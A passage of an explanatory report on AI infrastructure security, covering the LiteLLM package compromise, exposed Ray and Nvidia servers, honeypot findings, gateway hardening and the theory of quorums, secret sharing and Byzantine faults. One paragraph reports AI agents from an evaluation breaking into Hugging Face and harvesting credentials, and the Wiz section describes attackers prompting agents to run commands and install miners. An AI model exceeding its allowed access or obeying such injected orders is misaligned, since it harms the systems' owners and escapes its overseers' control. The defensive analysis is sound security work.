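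LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check for the malicious versions.

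The two versions received more than 119,000 downloads during the attack. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same length of time, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took the newest version. The number of affected machines is unknown and could be much smaller than the number of downloads, because an automated system may install the same package many times a day.

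People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specifies exact versions of its components. Customers of the project's hosted service were not affected either. But some people who had never chosen LiteLLM may have installed it, because other packages, including some for building AI agents, install it automatically.

This attack also shows that the independence assumed in the 20-key example can fail. LiteLLM is a programming library as well as a gateway, so a company could have 20 applications that each use it directly and store their own key. If all 20 had installed the newest version that morning, the attackers could have taken every key without breaking into a gateway. Dividing the keys among 20 owners would not have helped either if all of them had installed that version, because they would have shared the same flaw.

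Attackers can also use stolen credentials to compromise other packages. Datadog Security Labs links the LiteLLM attack to a campaign by a group called TeamPCP that had already compromised Trivy and several other targets. Three days after LiteLLM, the campaign spread to telnyx, a package for telephone services.

An owner has very little time to react once such code is running. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack on a Kubernetes cluster in Microsoft's cloud. Credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in a pod that served an AI model. A person would be unlikely even to read an alert in that time, so the damage depended mostly on what the pod could already access.

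### Shared credentials at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they started on a machine that processed datasets, collected cloud and cluster credentials and reached several internal clusters. The company's later timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), traces much of this reach to a connector that several clusters shared and whose account had mistakenly been given full administrative rights. The agents also read one stored secret that held 136 production keys, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). They read an internal database but did not write to it. They gained permission to change source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes.

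### Hardening a central gateway

Microsoft advises companies to guard an AI gateway as one of their most sensitive systems. Most of its recommendations limit what an intruder can reach, and a company can adopt them while keeping one gateway under one administrator.

The simplest defence is to keep the management interface off the public internet and require a login for every function. This would have stopped strangers from sending their first request directly to any of the three services. An attacker already inside the company's network could still try, so the owner also has to install security fixes promptly.

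Virtual keys with spending limits reduce the damage when somebody breaks into an application. If each of the 20 applications has a virtual key limited to $500 a month, a thief who steals one can spend at most that much before the gateway refuses further requests for the month. If all the applications shared the gateway's master key instead, the thief could spend the whole $10,000 budget and probably change the limits too. The gateway's limits do not help if the thief takes the provider keys from it, because the thief can then contact the providers directly. The company would also need limits on its provider accounts to guard against this.

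Microsoft also recommends moving provider keys out of environment variables and into a managed secret store, a separate service that releases keys only to approved programs. The LiteLLM attackers' first script would then have found fewer keys. An intruder who can run code as the gateway can still request any key the gateway is allowed to use, but the store can log each request, and the owner can cut off the gateway's access in one place.

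Least privilege means giving each program only the rights it needs. It would have helped most in the Kestra case, where denying access to the Docker socket would have stopped the attackers from using it to read other containers' secrets. It would have helped less with the LiteLLM database, because the gateway needs to read the records the attackers copied. Narrower rights would still protect anything else in that database, and a firewall that admits only the gateway would stop a thief from using the stolen password from another machine. At Hugging Face, a similar restriction kept the agents out of the company's main production database, which accepted only private connections and approved addresses, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*.

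An owner can also restrict outgoing traffic to the model providers and the few other services that the gateway needs. This would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM package from sending the data it collected to the lookalike address. It would have helped less against the last step of the Kestra attack, which saved the stolen data inside Kestra.

PyPI recommends pinning each package to an exact version, with a checksum that reveals any change to the file, and waiting a few days before installing new releases. A one-day wait would have been enough in March, when PyPI quarantined the malicious versions in under three hours. But waiting also delays urgent fixes, such as those for the flaws in Microsoft's LiteLLM case, so PyPI advises owners to let security updates through early.

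LiteLLM's developers are applying similar ideas to their own build system by separating tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments, and replacing permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones. A compromised scanner should no longer have access to a password that lets it publish a release. One project still controls the releases, but fewer of its tools can publish them.

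None of these measures stops an intruder who controls a running gateway from reading the prompts that pass through it or altering the answers. Splitting a secret or an approval among several holders could prevent the gateway from taking some actions alone, but a company that routes all its requests through one gateway still has to trust it with their contents.

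## Internet scans and decoy servers

Intrusion reports can't show how common break-ins are, so security researchers also scan the internet for servers that strangers can reach, and run decoy servers to see who attacks them.

A scanner sends a short request to each of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion standard addresses and records which machines answer. The reply often identifies the software. Ray's dashboard, for example, returns a recognisable page. Companies such as Shodan scan continuously and let customers search the results, so a researcher can sometimes get a count in minutes. Attackers use the same search engines. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, they start trying to exploit an AI service within hours after it appears in the results.

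A decoy, or honeypot, is a server that looks vulnerable, holds nothing of value and records what visitors do. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so nearly every visit is a scan or an attack. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an account of one such project, explains that a decoy is hard to build because it must let attackers do enough to seem real without letting them use it to attack other people. Zenity Labs spread its decoys over several cloud providers and regions, which helps to distinguish attackers who try every address from those with a particular target.

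### Counts of exposed servers

In November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan data to count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first ShadowRay campaign. But the caption to their map describes a tenfold increase to more than 200,000, which would imply about 20,000 earlier. They warn that some of the servers are honeypots, without estimating how many. Honeypots may account for part of the growth, because publicity about an attack gives security companies a reason to imitate its target.

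The security company Lava made a smaller but more careful count in 2026. It looked for DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that publishes the temperature, memory use, workload and errors of a server's GPUs for monitoring software. In four scans between March and May, Lava found more than 2,000 servers that let anyone read this information, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and had more than 12,000 GPUs, which Lava valued at $100 million. Each GPU reports a unique identifier, so Lava could avoid counting any twice.

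DCGM Exporter monitors servers rather than coordinating their work. A stranger who reads its output learns what hardware the owner has and how busy it is, but can't submit a job. The count therefore doesn't directly measure how many schedulers are open, but it does show that hundreds of organisations left management software on expensive AI servers open to the internet.

The GPUs' locations are less certain than the totals. Help Net Security reported that 1,967 of the GPUs were in China, but two weeks later The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) gave Lava's figure as 4,724. Lava cautioned that an internet address does not prove where a machine is, because its owner can route traffic through another country.

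### Why exposed does not mean compromised

People who run scans often call a server "exposed" if it merely responds to a connection from an outsider. The server is vulnerable only if an outsider could use that connection to do harm, and compromised only if someone has already done so.

Nearly all the real Ray servers exposed to the internet were probably vulnerable, because Ray still had no built-in authentication at the time of the count. The main uncertainty is how many of the 230,000 were real. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that some were vulnerable or already compromised, but did not say how many.

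The gap is wider with DCGM Exporter. About a quarter of the exposed servers also offered profiling pages, which programmers use to find out why programs are slow. Some of these pages keep a request open for as long as the visitor asks, so a stranger who sends many requests at once can make the exporter run out of memory and crash. The owner can then no longer monitor the GPUs, and training or inference on the same machine may slow down. Nvidia published the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, on 28 July 2026 and rated its severity at 8.2 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists no known exploitation, although that assessment dates from the day of publication.

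Lava also counted baseboard management controllers, small computers built into servers that let someone remotely switch the server on and off or reinstall its operating system. On 6 May 2026, 36,872 of them were reachable from the public internet, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Of these, 24,650 disclosed a code calculated from an account's password before the visitor had logged in. An attacker can test guesses against this code without contacting the server again. Lava judged that about a third of the passwords could be recovered from these codes, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

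| Software or device | Date of scan | Exposed | Vulnerable | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | November 2025 | Over 230,000, including honeypots | A portion, size not given | Some, number not given |
| DCGM Exporter | March–May 2026 | Over 2,000 | About a quarter | None on record at publication |
| Server management controllers | May 2026 | 36,872 | 24,650 gave out password codes | One displayed a ransom note |

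Researchers can count exposed servers more easily than vulnerable ones, partly because a conclusive test may amount to a break-in. For example, a researcher can prove that a Ray server runs strangers' commands only by running one on it. Lava recovered passwords from two controllers at a GPU provider whose published policy allowed testing, then stopped and reported the problem. Scans also miss every server behind a firewall, including those that an intruder inside the network could reach.

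### What attackers did to Wiz's decoys

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports 90 days of observations from decoys that imitated AI services. The imitated services included LiteLLM; LangChain, Langflow and Flowise, which developers use to build agents and workflows; Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine; and ChromaDB, a database for AI applications.

Attackers targeted the LiteLLM decoys through the tool-testing flaw also used in Microsoft's LiteLLM case. They submitted a fake tool whose startup command downloaded a cryptominer. The fake tool then returned the expected reply, so the test appeared to succeed, and the attack script deleted the downloaded files while the miner kept running.

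Other attackers exploited a mistake in how LiteLLM checked logins to its tool connections. If a token failed the check, LiteLLM created an empty user record with no restrictions instead of refusing the request. Attackers could therefore send the letter "x" as a token and get full access to the tools, as they could with any other token.

LiteLLM's master key was not in a file on the disk, so some attackers read it from the memory of the running program, which requires knowing how LiteLLM's code is organised. On decoys that still had the default master key, attackers asked the model to identify itself. Wiz suggests that the answer helps an attacker decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on.

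Attackers tried to give orders in ordinary language to decoys that ran agents. They wanted the agent to run a command that would make its machine look up a domain name they controlled. The lookup showed them that the agent had obeyed, even though they could not see its output. They then had the agent fetch further commands, and successful sessions ended with a cryptominer. Wiz did not capture the prompts, and inferred their likely form from the commands that ran and from published examples. The commands are still good evidence that attackers try this outside laboratories.

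Wiz does not report how soon the first attack came, how many decoys it ran or how many attacks it recorded. Other observations suggest that owners have little time to secure their systems. Zenity Labs saw attacks on its decoys almost immediately, and saw attackers exploit several flaws within a day of their publication. Earlier research by Wiz, which van Klinken cites, found that attackers reached a new Kubernetes cluster after an average of 18 minutes on Microsoft's managed service and 28 on Amazon's.

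Wiz advises owners to treat any AI service that is on the internet without authentication as already compromised. This is sensible advice for an owner, but it doesn't mean that attackers control all 230,000 Ray servers in Oligo's count. A decoy shows what happens to a server built to admit attackers, but not what share of real servers they have entered, and it provides little evidence about intruders who choose their targets. Some attackers also avoid decoys. Rankiteo (2026) describes a botnet called NadMesh that stops trying an address after ten failed infections for this reason.

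### What the 282 per cent rise counts

Owners' monitoring provides another measure of attackers' activity. Unit 42's *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments*, published in April 2026, reports that operations against Kubernetes, including token theft, rose by 282 per cent in a year. This figure is based on alerts from Unit 42's monitoring of Kubernetes environments, and only those it associates with token theft, although Van Klinken describes it as a rise in attack attempts. The alerts rose from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025.

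One intruder can trigger many alerts, and harmless activity can trigger some, so the number of alerts is not the number of attacks. The 50 customers with the most alerts accounted for 97.6 per cent of the total, which makes it a poor guide to what a typical Kubernetes owner experienced.

December 2025 produced 275,210 alerts, or 59 per cent of that year's total. Unit 42 attributes the jump to React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web toolkit that let strangers run code inside pods. Excluding December from both years, alerts rose 70 per cent, from 113,176 to 192,448, so most of the headline figure comes from this one flaw. The toolkit's developers disclosed the flaw on 3 December, and Unit 42 saw the first attacks on cloud systems between 5 and 7 December. The flaw affected clusters with different owners because they ran web applications with the same weakness.

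### Many owners with one flaw

IronErn440 reached many Ray clusters through one shared flaw, even though the clusters had separate owners. Separate ownership also means that nobody can fix such a flaw for everyone.

The profiling pages that Lava found on DCGM Exporter were available by default. Lava first assumed that the servers' owners had made a mistake, but it got the same result when it ran Nvidia's official package unchanged. Hundreds of servers were vulnerable because their owners had installed the same product as supplied. About three-quarters of the exposed servers did not offer the profiling pages, possibly because their owners ran other versions or had blocked the pages. Separate administration sometimes produces useful variety, but owners can hardly rely on it.

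Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 4.8.2, which each owner then had to install. Voltage Park, which owns GPU servers and rents them out, could not update the 71 exposed exporters on its network itself because its customers had installed them. Its security team had to contact those customers. Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's chief technology officer, told Cybernews in *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* that customers often don't know what they are inheriting or exposing.

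The management controllers are harder still to fix. The weakness is in the protocol they use to communicate, so there is no patch, and every manufacturer that uses it has the same problem. Mark Stockley of the security company ThreatDown points out in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* that there is no common way to update the controllers. Administrators also hesitate to update them because a failed update could cut off remote access to the server.

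Giving each server its own factory password provides limited protection. Supermicro, which made most of the controllers that answered, gives each one a different password, but every password consists of ten capital letters. That allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, combinations, and Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. A long random password is much safer, but each owner has to know to set one.

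### One provider with many customers

On a managed service, the provider runs the software for all its customers and can repair it for all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 clusters share a flaw. If they have separate owners, and each week the owners of half the remaining vulnerable clusters install the fix, 500 clusters are still vulnerable after one week and about 60 after four. If a single provider runs all 1,000 and takes a week to install the fix, none are vulnerable after that week. These numbers are invented, but some real clusters do stay vulnerable for a long time. Attackers were still taking over Ray clusters through the open job server two years after it was publicly disclosed.

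The provider's advantage is smaller in the first few days, when attackers may already be exploiting the flaw and all 1,000 clusters are vulnerable under either arrangement. Advance warning can help, and Nvidia has a programme that tells members about flaws before they become public so that they can prepare fixes. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, urge neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to join it. Nvidia could hardly include thousands of small owners without details of the flaws leaking.

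With a managed service, one mistake by the provider can expose every customer. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. At some they could see information about other customers, including banks, AI labs and, in one case, a national intelligence agency. At one provider, several weaknesses combined to let one customer run commands on another's systems, which they demonstrated using two accounts of their own. Unit 42's *Cloud Cybersecurity Research* describes an older case, Azurescape, in which a customer of Microsoft's container service could break out of a container, obtain a powerful token and take over the API server of a shared cluster, gaining control of every other customer's containers there.

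The SemiAnalysis findings also show the advantage of having a single operator to contact. After the researchers reported the exposure that included the intelligence agency, the provider fixed it within a week, and the researchers checked the fix. No provider they contacted missed the researchers' 90-day repair deadline, but they sometimes had to pressure a provider first by telling its customers and investors about the problem.

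A provider can keep the ability to repair all its systems centrally without letting one mistake expose every customer. Nanos and colleagues criticise designs in which a container or virtual machine is the only barrier between customers on the same hardware, and recommend several layers of protection. They report that leading AI labs go further, renting whole machines and generally giving the provider only read access. This makes a lab less exposed to its provider's mistakes, but the lab has to install more fixes itself, which is easier for a company with a large security team than for a startup.

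## What theory says about spreading control

Intrusion reports and scans can't show how a differently designed system would have fared, but designers can use theory to compare systems. They state how many machines there are, what the machines need from each other and what an attacker can do, then work out what follows. The results can be exact, but they hold only under their assumptions, the most important of which is usually that machines fail independently.

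### Networks that lose machines

The classic case for distribution comes from Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who wanted a communications network that would still work after a nuclear attack. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, counted a station as surviving only if it escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of other survivors. A star-shaped network does badly by this measure, because an enemy who destroys the centre cuts every station off from every other.

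Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations that could pass messages along any route still open. With about three times the minimum number of links needed to connect the stations, even very heavy attacks cut off almost none of the surviving stations. Adding more links helped little. Beyond a certain level of attack, though, the grid deteriorated rapidly.

The stations also had to be able to choose a new route after the damage. When Baran limited each pair of stations to three fixed routes, even slightly unreliable stations or links caused a marked loss of communication. Spare machines are much less useful if the system can't switch to them freely.

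Baran assumed that the stations were far enough apart that one weapon was unlikely to destroy two, so the enemy needed a separate weapon for each. Software attackers can often use the same attack on many systems, as IronErn440 did across Ray clusters.

In Baran's grid, every station has a similar number of links, but networks that grow without a plan often develop hubs. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the nodes had fairly similar numbers of links. In the other, new nodes tended to connect to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs.

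Removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random from the network with hubs did not change the average distance between the remaining nodes, because most nodes had few links and few routes ran through them. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled the distance. The network with hubs broke apart when about 18 per cent of its nodes were removed in a targeted way. The even network broke apart at about 28 per cent, whether the removals were targeted or random.

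The effect was stronger on a map of the real internet, in which each of 6,209 nodes was a separately run network. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change the distances between those left, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled them, and removing about 3 per cent in this way broke the internet up. That map is more than 25 years old and ignores the capacity of each link, so the 3 per cent figure should not be applied to today's internet. The result still suggests that a volunteer AI network may be vulnerable to attack even if it copes well with volunteers switching off their computers. If most participants find each other through a few well-known servers, the network could cope with such departures for years and still collapse when somebody attacks those servers.

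Both studies assume that a lost node stops working. An attacker who takes over a coordinator can keep it running and use it, so the effects of a takeover have to be calculated differently.

### Five coordinators instead of one

To illustrate, suppose an AI cluster has one coordinator, and attackers have a 5 per cent chance of compromising it in a given year. The owner replaces it with five coordinators, each with the same 5 per cent risk, and configures the workers to carry out an action only if at least three coordinators approve it. Suppose also that the break-ins are independent and that a compromised coordinator stays compromised for the rest of the year.

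To force through an action that honest coordinators would refuse, an attacker must now compromise three of the five. Blocking all action also takes three, because the remaining two can't supply three approvals. The chance that attackers compromise exactly *k* of the five is:

*P*(*k*) = *C*(5, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(5 − *k*)

Here *C*(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* coordinators out of five. For three or more:

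- *P*(3) = 10 × 0.000125 × 0.9025 = 0.001128
- *P*(4) = 5 × 0.00000625 × 0.95 = 0.000030
- *P*(5) = 0.0000003

These add up to about 0.00116, or 0.12 per cent, so a takeover is about 43 times less likely than with one coordinator.

If each coordinator also holds a full copy of a secret, such as the key to the storage that contains the finished model, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them to get it. The chance that all five escape is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, so spreading control raises the chance of a leak from 5 per cent to about 22.6 per cent, even though it protects the cluster's integrity.

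### When one flaw hits all five

The 0.12 per cent figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that attackers find a flaw that lets them into all five coordinators at once. The chance of a takeover becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.021

The total chance of a takeover is about 2.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Adding more coordinators of the same kind would barely reduce it. With nine coordinators and five approvals required, the chance of a takeover through separate break-ins is only about 0.003 per cent, but the shared flaw keeps the total at 2 per cent.

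A single coordinator running the same software would have the same flaw, which would raise its risk from 5 to 6.9 per cent. Five coordinators are therefore still about three times safer against takeover, though that is far less than 43 times.

In *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) wrote that a planner should choose the kind of redundancy that makes disturbances look roughly independent for each added element. If the planner fully succeeds, steadily adding elements can improve reliability exponentially.

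Real systems often fall short of this, as the open Ray clusters and the malicious LiteLLM release showed. Google Cloud's 2025 outage also came from a shared flaw, though no attacker was involved. An administrator password that opens all five coordinators has the same effect as a flaw in the software they share.

An owner can reduce the risk by running different software on different coordinators. Suppose two coordinators run product A, two run product B and one runs product C, and each product has an independent 2 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes every copy. A single flaw then exposes at most two coordinators, so an attacker who needs three must combine it with another flaw or a separate break-in. The total risk of a takeover is about 0.8 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent when all five run the same product.

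If every coordinator holds the whole secret, however, using three products instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 24.2 to 27.2 per cent, because a flaw in any of them exposes the secret. The owner must also learn, configure and patch three products, and in practice might do each job less well.

### Splitting a secret among the coordinators

The owner can greatly reduce the chance of a leak by giving each coordinator a share of the secret instead of a copy. The standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, uses the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

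Suppose the secret is the number 7. The owner picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². The five coordinators receive its values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The secret is the value at *x* = 0, which no coordinator receives. The first three coordinators can recover it together:

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two coordinators can't, because every possible secret has a curve that passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and remainders after division by a prime, so that two shares give no information about the secret.

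An attacker now needs three shares, so the chance of a leak falls from 22.6 per cent to 0.12 per cent, or to 2.1 per cent with the shared flaw. The coordinators can also lose the secret for good if only two shares survive, because they need three to rebuild it.

An attacker can also collect shares over time. A share copied in March remains usable even if its coordinator is cleaned in April, and the attacker can steal two more later. The owner therefore has to issue new shares from time to time and make sure the coordinators delete the old ones.

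The biggest difficulty is using the secret. If one machine collects three shares and rebuilds the key, an attacker can again steal the key from a single place. Threshold signatures avoid this for keys that sign things such as approved model releases. Three coordinators each compute part of a signature from their own share, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone rebuilding the key. This takes extra computation and messages. It also doesn't work with an ordinary API key for a model provider, because an AI gateway has to send the whole key with each request.

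### Coordinators that lie

A compromised coordinator can send different messages to different machines, which is harder to handle than a coordinator that stops responding. Before Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, people generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor, according to Microsoft Research's page on the paper. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by the same three researchers, explained why it can't, using a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The term "Byzantine fault" comes from this story.

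Suppose coordinator A sends an instruction, either "run" or "cancel", to coordinators B and C. Honest receivers must take the same action, and if A is honest, they must follow its instruction. B and C can compare what they received.

1. A is honest and tells both to run. C is compromised and falsely tells B that A said "cancel". B now has "run" from A and "cancel" from C. Since A is honest, B must run.
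2. A is compromised, and tells B to run and C to cancel. C honestly tells B that A said "cancel". B has exactly the same messages as in the first case, so it must again run.
3. The same reasoning applies to C. In the second case C has "cancel" from A and "run" from B, and it can't rule out that A is honest and B is lying, so it must cancel.

So in the second case, B and C are both honest, yet one runs the job and the other cancels it. Further messages don't help, because a consistent liar can make the two cases look alike. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one and refer them to a rigorous proof in the earlier paper.

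A fourth coordinator, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the other two what A told them, and each then follows the majority of its three values. If D lies and the others are honest, B and C each have two true values and one false one. If A lies and the others are honest, B, C and D end up with the same three values, so they all reach the same decision.

Reaching agreement despite *f* faulty machines that may send false messages takes at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total. If six machines could agree despite two faulty ones, then three machines could each simulate two of the six and agree despite one faulty machine, which is impossible.

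The same bound follows from the way quorums overlap. If *f* of *n* participants might never reply, the others must be able to decide with *n* − *f* votes. Any two groups of *n* − *f* participants share at least *n* − 2*f* members. At least one of these shared members must be honest, because dishonest ones could vote for one decision in the first group and a contradictory one in the second. Up to *f* participants could be dishonest, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, which means that *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

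If a job needs approval from three of five coordinators, a single compromised coordinator can get two conflicting jobs approved. Suppose two honest coordinators approve one job for a set of GPUs and two others approve a different job for the same GPUs. The compromised coordinator can approve both, giving each job three approvals. Requiring four approvals prevents this, because any two groups of four have three members in common, but it also lets two compromised coordinators block every job.

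| Approvals needed | To force an action honest coordinators refuse | To get two contradictory actions approved | To block all action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 compromised (0.12%) | 1 compromised (22.6%) | 3 compromised (0.12%) |
| 4 of 5 | 4 compromised (0.003%) | 3 compromised (0.12%) | 2 compromised (2.3%) |
| 5 of 5 | 5 compromised (0.00003%) | 5 compromised (0.00003%) | 1 compromised (22.6%) |

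The percentages assume that break-ins are independent and that the coordinators share no flaw. The chances of contradictory actions are upper limits, because the honest coordinators must also disagree, either by chance or because the attacker makes them.

Digital signatures can relax the bound if messages arrive within a known time. If A signs its instructions and nobody can forge its signature, B and C can show each other the two contradictory messages and prove that A lied, so three participants can tolerate one liar. Without a known limit on delivery time, B can't tell whether C's evidence is late or was never sent. B then can't safely wait for the evidence, and the argument from overlapping quorums applies again.

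Many replicated systems offer a weaker guarantee because their designers assume that a machine may stop responding but will never respond incorrectly. Gilbert and Lynch explain in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012) that, under that assumption, a system can reach agreement as long as fewer than half its servers crash and the network eventually becomes reliable enough. The database that stores a Kubernetes cluster's state works this way, so with five members it can survive two crashes. In most such systems, one server acts as leader and the others copy its records. An intruder who controls the leader can send them false records, and a design that only handles crashes has no defence against this.

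Even a system that works when some participants lie guarantees only that the honest ones act on the same input. They can all agree on a malicious instruction, as they would have if it had been sent with the token stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange. Requiring three approvals adds much protection only if each coordinator checks something that a thief with one token can't supply to all of them, such as permission from a different person.

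(In shared training the participants send gradients instead of votes, and robust aggregation has a similar purpose.)

### One attacker with many identities

All these calculations depend on knowing how many separate participants there are. An owner who installs five coordinators has that number, but in a permissionless network one attacker can join under many names. Five honest participants can tolerate two false identities, because tolerating two liars requires 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 participants in total. If the attacker adds a third false identity, the total rises to only eight, and tolerating three liars requires ten.

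Peer-to-peer systems often give the same task to several machines to guard against loss or tampering, or divide a task so that no machine sees all of it. Both methods fail if the machines secretly belong to one attacker. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether participants could detect false identities, where one attacker poses as many participants, without a central authority. He assumed a very favourable network, in which every message reached everyone and cryptography worked, but found that false identities were still always possible under realistic conditions.

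Without an authority to vouch for them, two participants can prove they are different only by doing something that one could not do alone. A network might require each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. In one such puzzle, the verifier chooses a random number, and the newcomer must find other numbers that, when combined with it and put through a standard scrambling function, give a binary result ending in a certain number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation.

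Douceur showed that an attacker with *r* times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as *r* participants. This is a serious problem for AI networks because their members' hardware can range from one gaming computer to a data centre. If the minimum is one GPU, someone with a thousand GPUs can pass as a thousand members. The attacker may not have to pay for them. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers controlled a cluster of more than a thousand machines that belonged to somebody else.

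The network also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can create any number of identities by solving the puzzle under one name and then reusing the same processor to solve it under the next. Simultaneous tests are hardly practical in a large network that people join at all hours. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the verifier can keep asking for random pieces of the data each member promised to store, but the data takes up most of the member's disk.

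Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs *q* existing members to vouch for them, an attacker who controls *q* identities can admit as many more as they like.

Networks therefore use substitutes for identity. One is approval by a trusted organisation, which confirms that each member is distinct. Douceur considered this the only general solution. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that somebody usually has to check identities by hand or in person, and that the organisation has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Approval also brings back a central point that an attacker can compromise.

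This authority is easy to overlook. Douceur gives the example of CFS, a shared storage system that identified each machine partly by its internet address. CFS had no central body that admitted machines, but it relied on the organisation that allocates internet addresses. A later change to how addresses worked could weaken CFS even if its code stayed the same.

Another substitute is stake, where members deposit money and the network counts deposits instead of names. An attacker who splits $1,000 among a hundred identities gains no influence. Proof of work done has the same effect with computing, since a hundred identities sharing one GPU can do only one GPU's worth of work. Both methods remove the reward for false names, but anyone rich enough can still attack the network, and both assume that no attacker or group of attackers controls too much of the total money or hardware.

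### When the network splits

Coordinators spread over several places can also lose contact with each other. Suppose the network between the five fails, leaving three on one side and two on the other. The owner then discovers that someone has stolen a token and cancels it. The three coordinators on the owner's side record the change, but the other two don't receive the update.

The thief now presents the token to one of the two coordinators. If that coordinator answers from its old records, it lets the thief in. If it waits until it can ask the others, the thief and every legitimate user on that side have to wait too.

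Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), proved that no design can guarantee both consistency and availability when messages between machines can be lost. They define consistency as behaving like a single machine that handles one request at a time, and availability as answering every request that reaches a working machine. Their proof supposes that all messages between two groups of machines are lost. If a record is changed in one group and then read in the other, the second group can only return the old value or fail to answer. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) traces distributed-systems researchers' knowledge of this trade-off to work in the 1970s.

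Requiring three approvals puts consistency ahead of availability. If a network failure splits the five coordinators into groups of three and two, the group of three can continue and the group of two has to stop. If they are split into groups of two, two and one, nobody can approve anything. An attacker who can cut the right connections can therefore stop the system without compromising any coordinator. Delaying messages can have the same effect. Gilbert and Lynch's 2012 review describes a 1985 proof that if messages may take any length of time, no protocol can guarantee agreement once even one machine might crash. Practical systems get around this by assuming that the network will eventually deliver messages promptly for long enough to reach agreement.

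The choice can differ between the system's functions. An owner could let each side keep answering users with the current model but refuse new keys, new machines and replacement models until three coordinators are in contact. Ray makes a similar distinction while its cluster records are unavailable. Gilbert and Lynch also describe a compromise in which a system with timers may return old information during a split but must catch up within a fixed time after the connection returns.

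### What agreement costs in messages

A single coordinator can instruct *n* workers with *n* messages. In Lamport and colleagues' method, participants repeatedly pass on what they have heard, and the number of messages grows very fast. The last round takes 6 messages with one liar among four participants, 120 with two among seven, and 3,024 with three among ten.

Later protocols need far fewer messages, but a vote in which everyone sends a message to everyone else still takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 20 for five participants and 999,000 for a thousand. Designers of large systems therefore often let a small committee decide for everyone. The five coordinators are such a committee. They could direct thousands of workers without much extra traffic, but they also give an attacker a short list of machines to target.

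Decentralising the work itself can reduce traffic, because data no longer has to pass through a central coordinator. Kløvedal, Plyukhin and colleagues (2026), in *Accompanist*, built a system in which services carry out a shared workflow by sending data directly to each other. Its median completion time was 5.9 times better than that of an established framework with a central orchestrator, which they attribute to the difference in architecture. The drawback is that no single database records how far each workflow has got. Accompanist recovers from crashes by running steps again, which works only if repeating a step does no harm and messages are stored where a crash can't erase them.

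Comparisons of centralised and decentralised designs sometimes mistake speed for security. In *Centralized vs. Decentralized Security for Space AI Systems?*, Schmitt and Lacoste (2025) simulated AI models that direct satellites' defences. With 100 satellites, a central model on the ground took 139 to 225 milliseconds to respond, while models on board took about 24. They call the decentralised design more secure, but their experiments measured only accuracy and response time.

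## Experiments on shared training with poisoned updates

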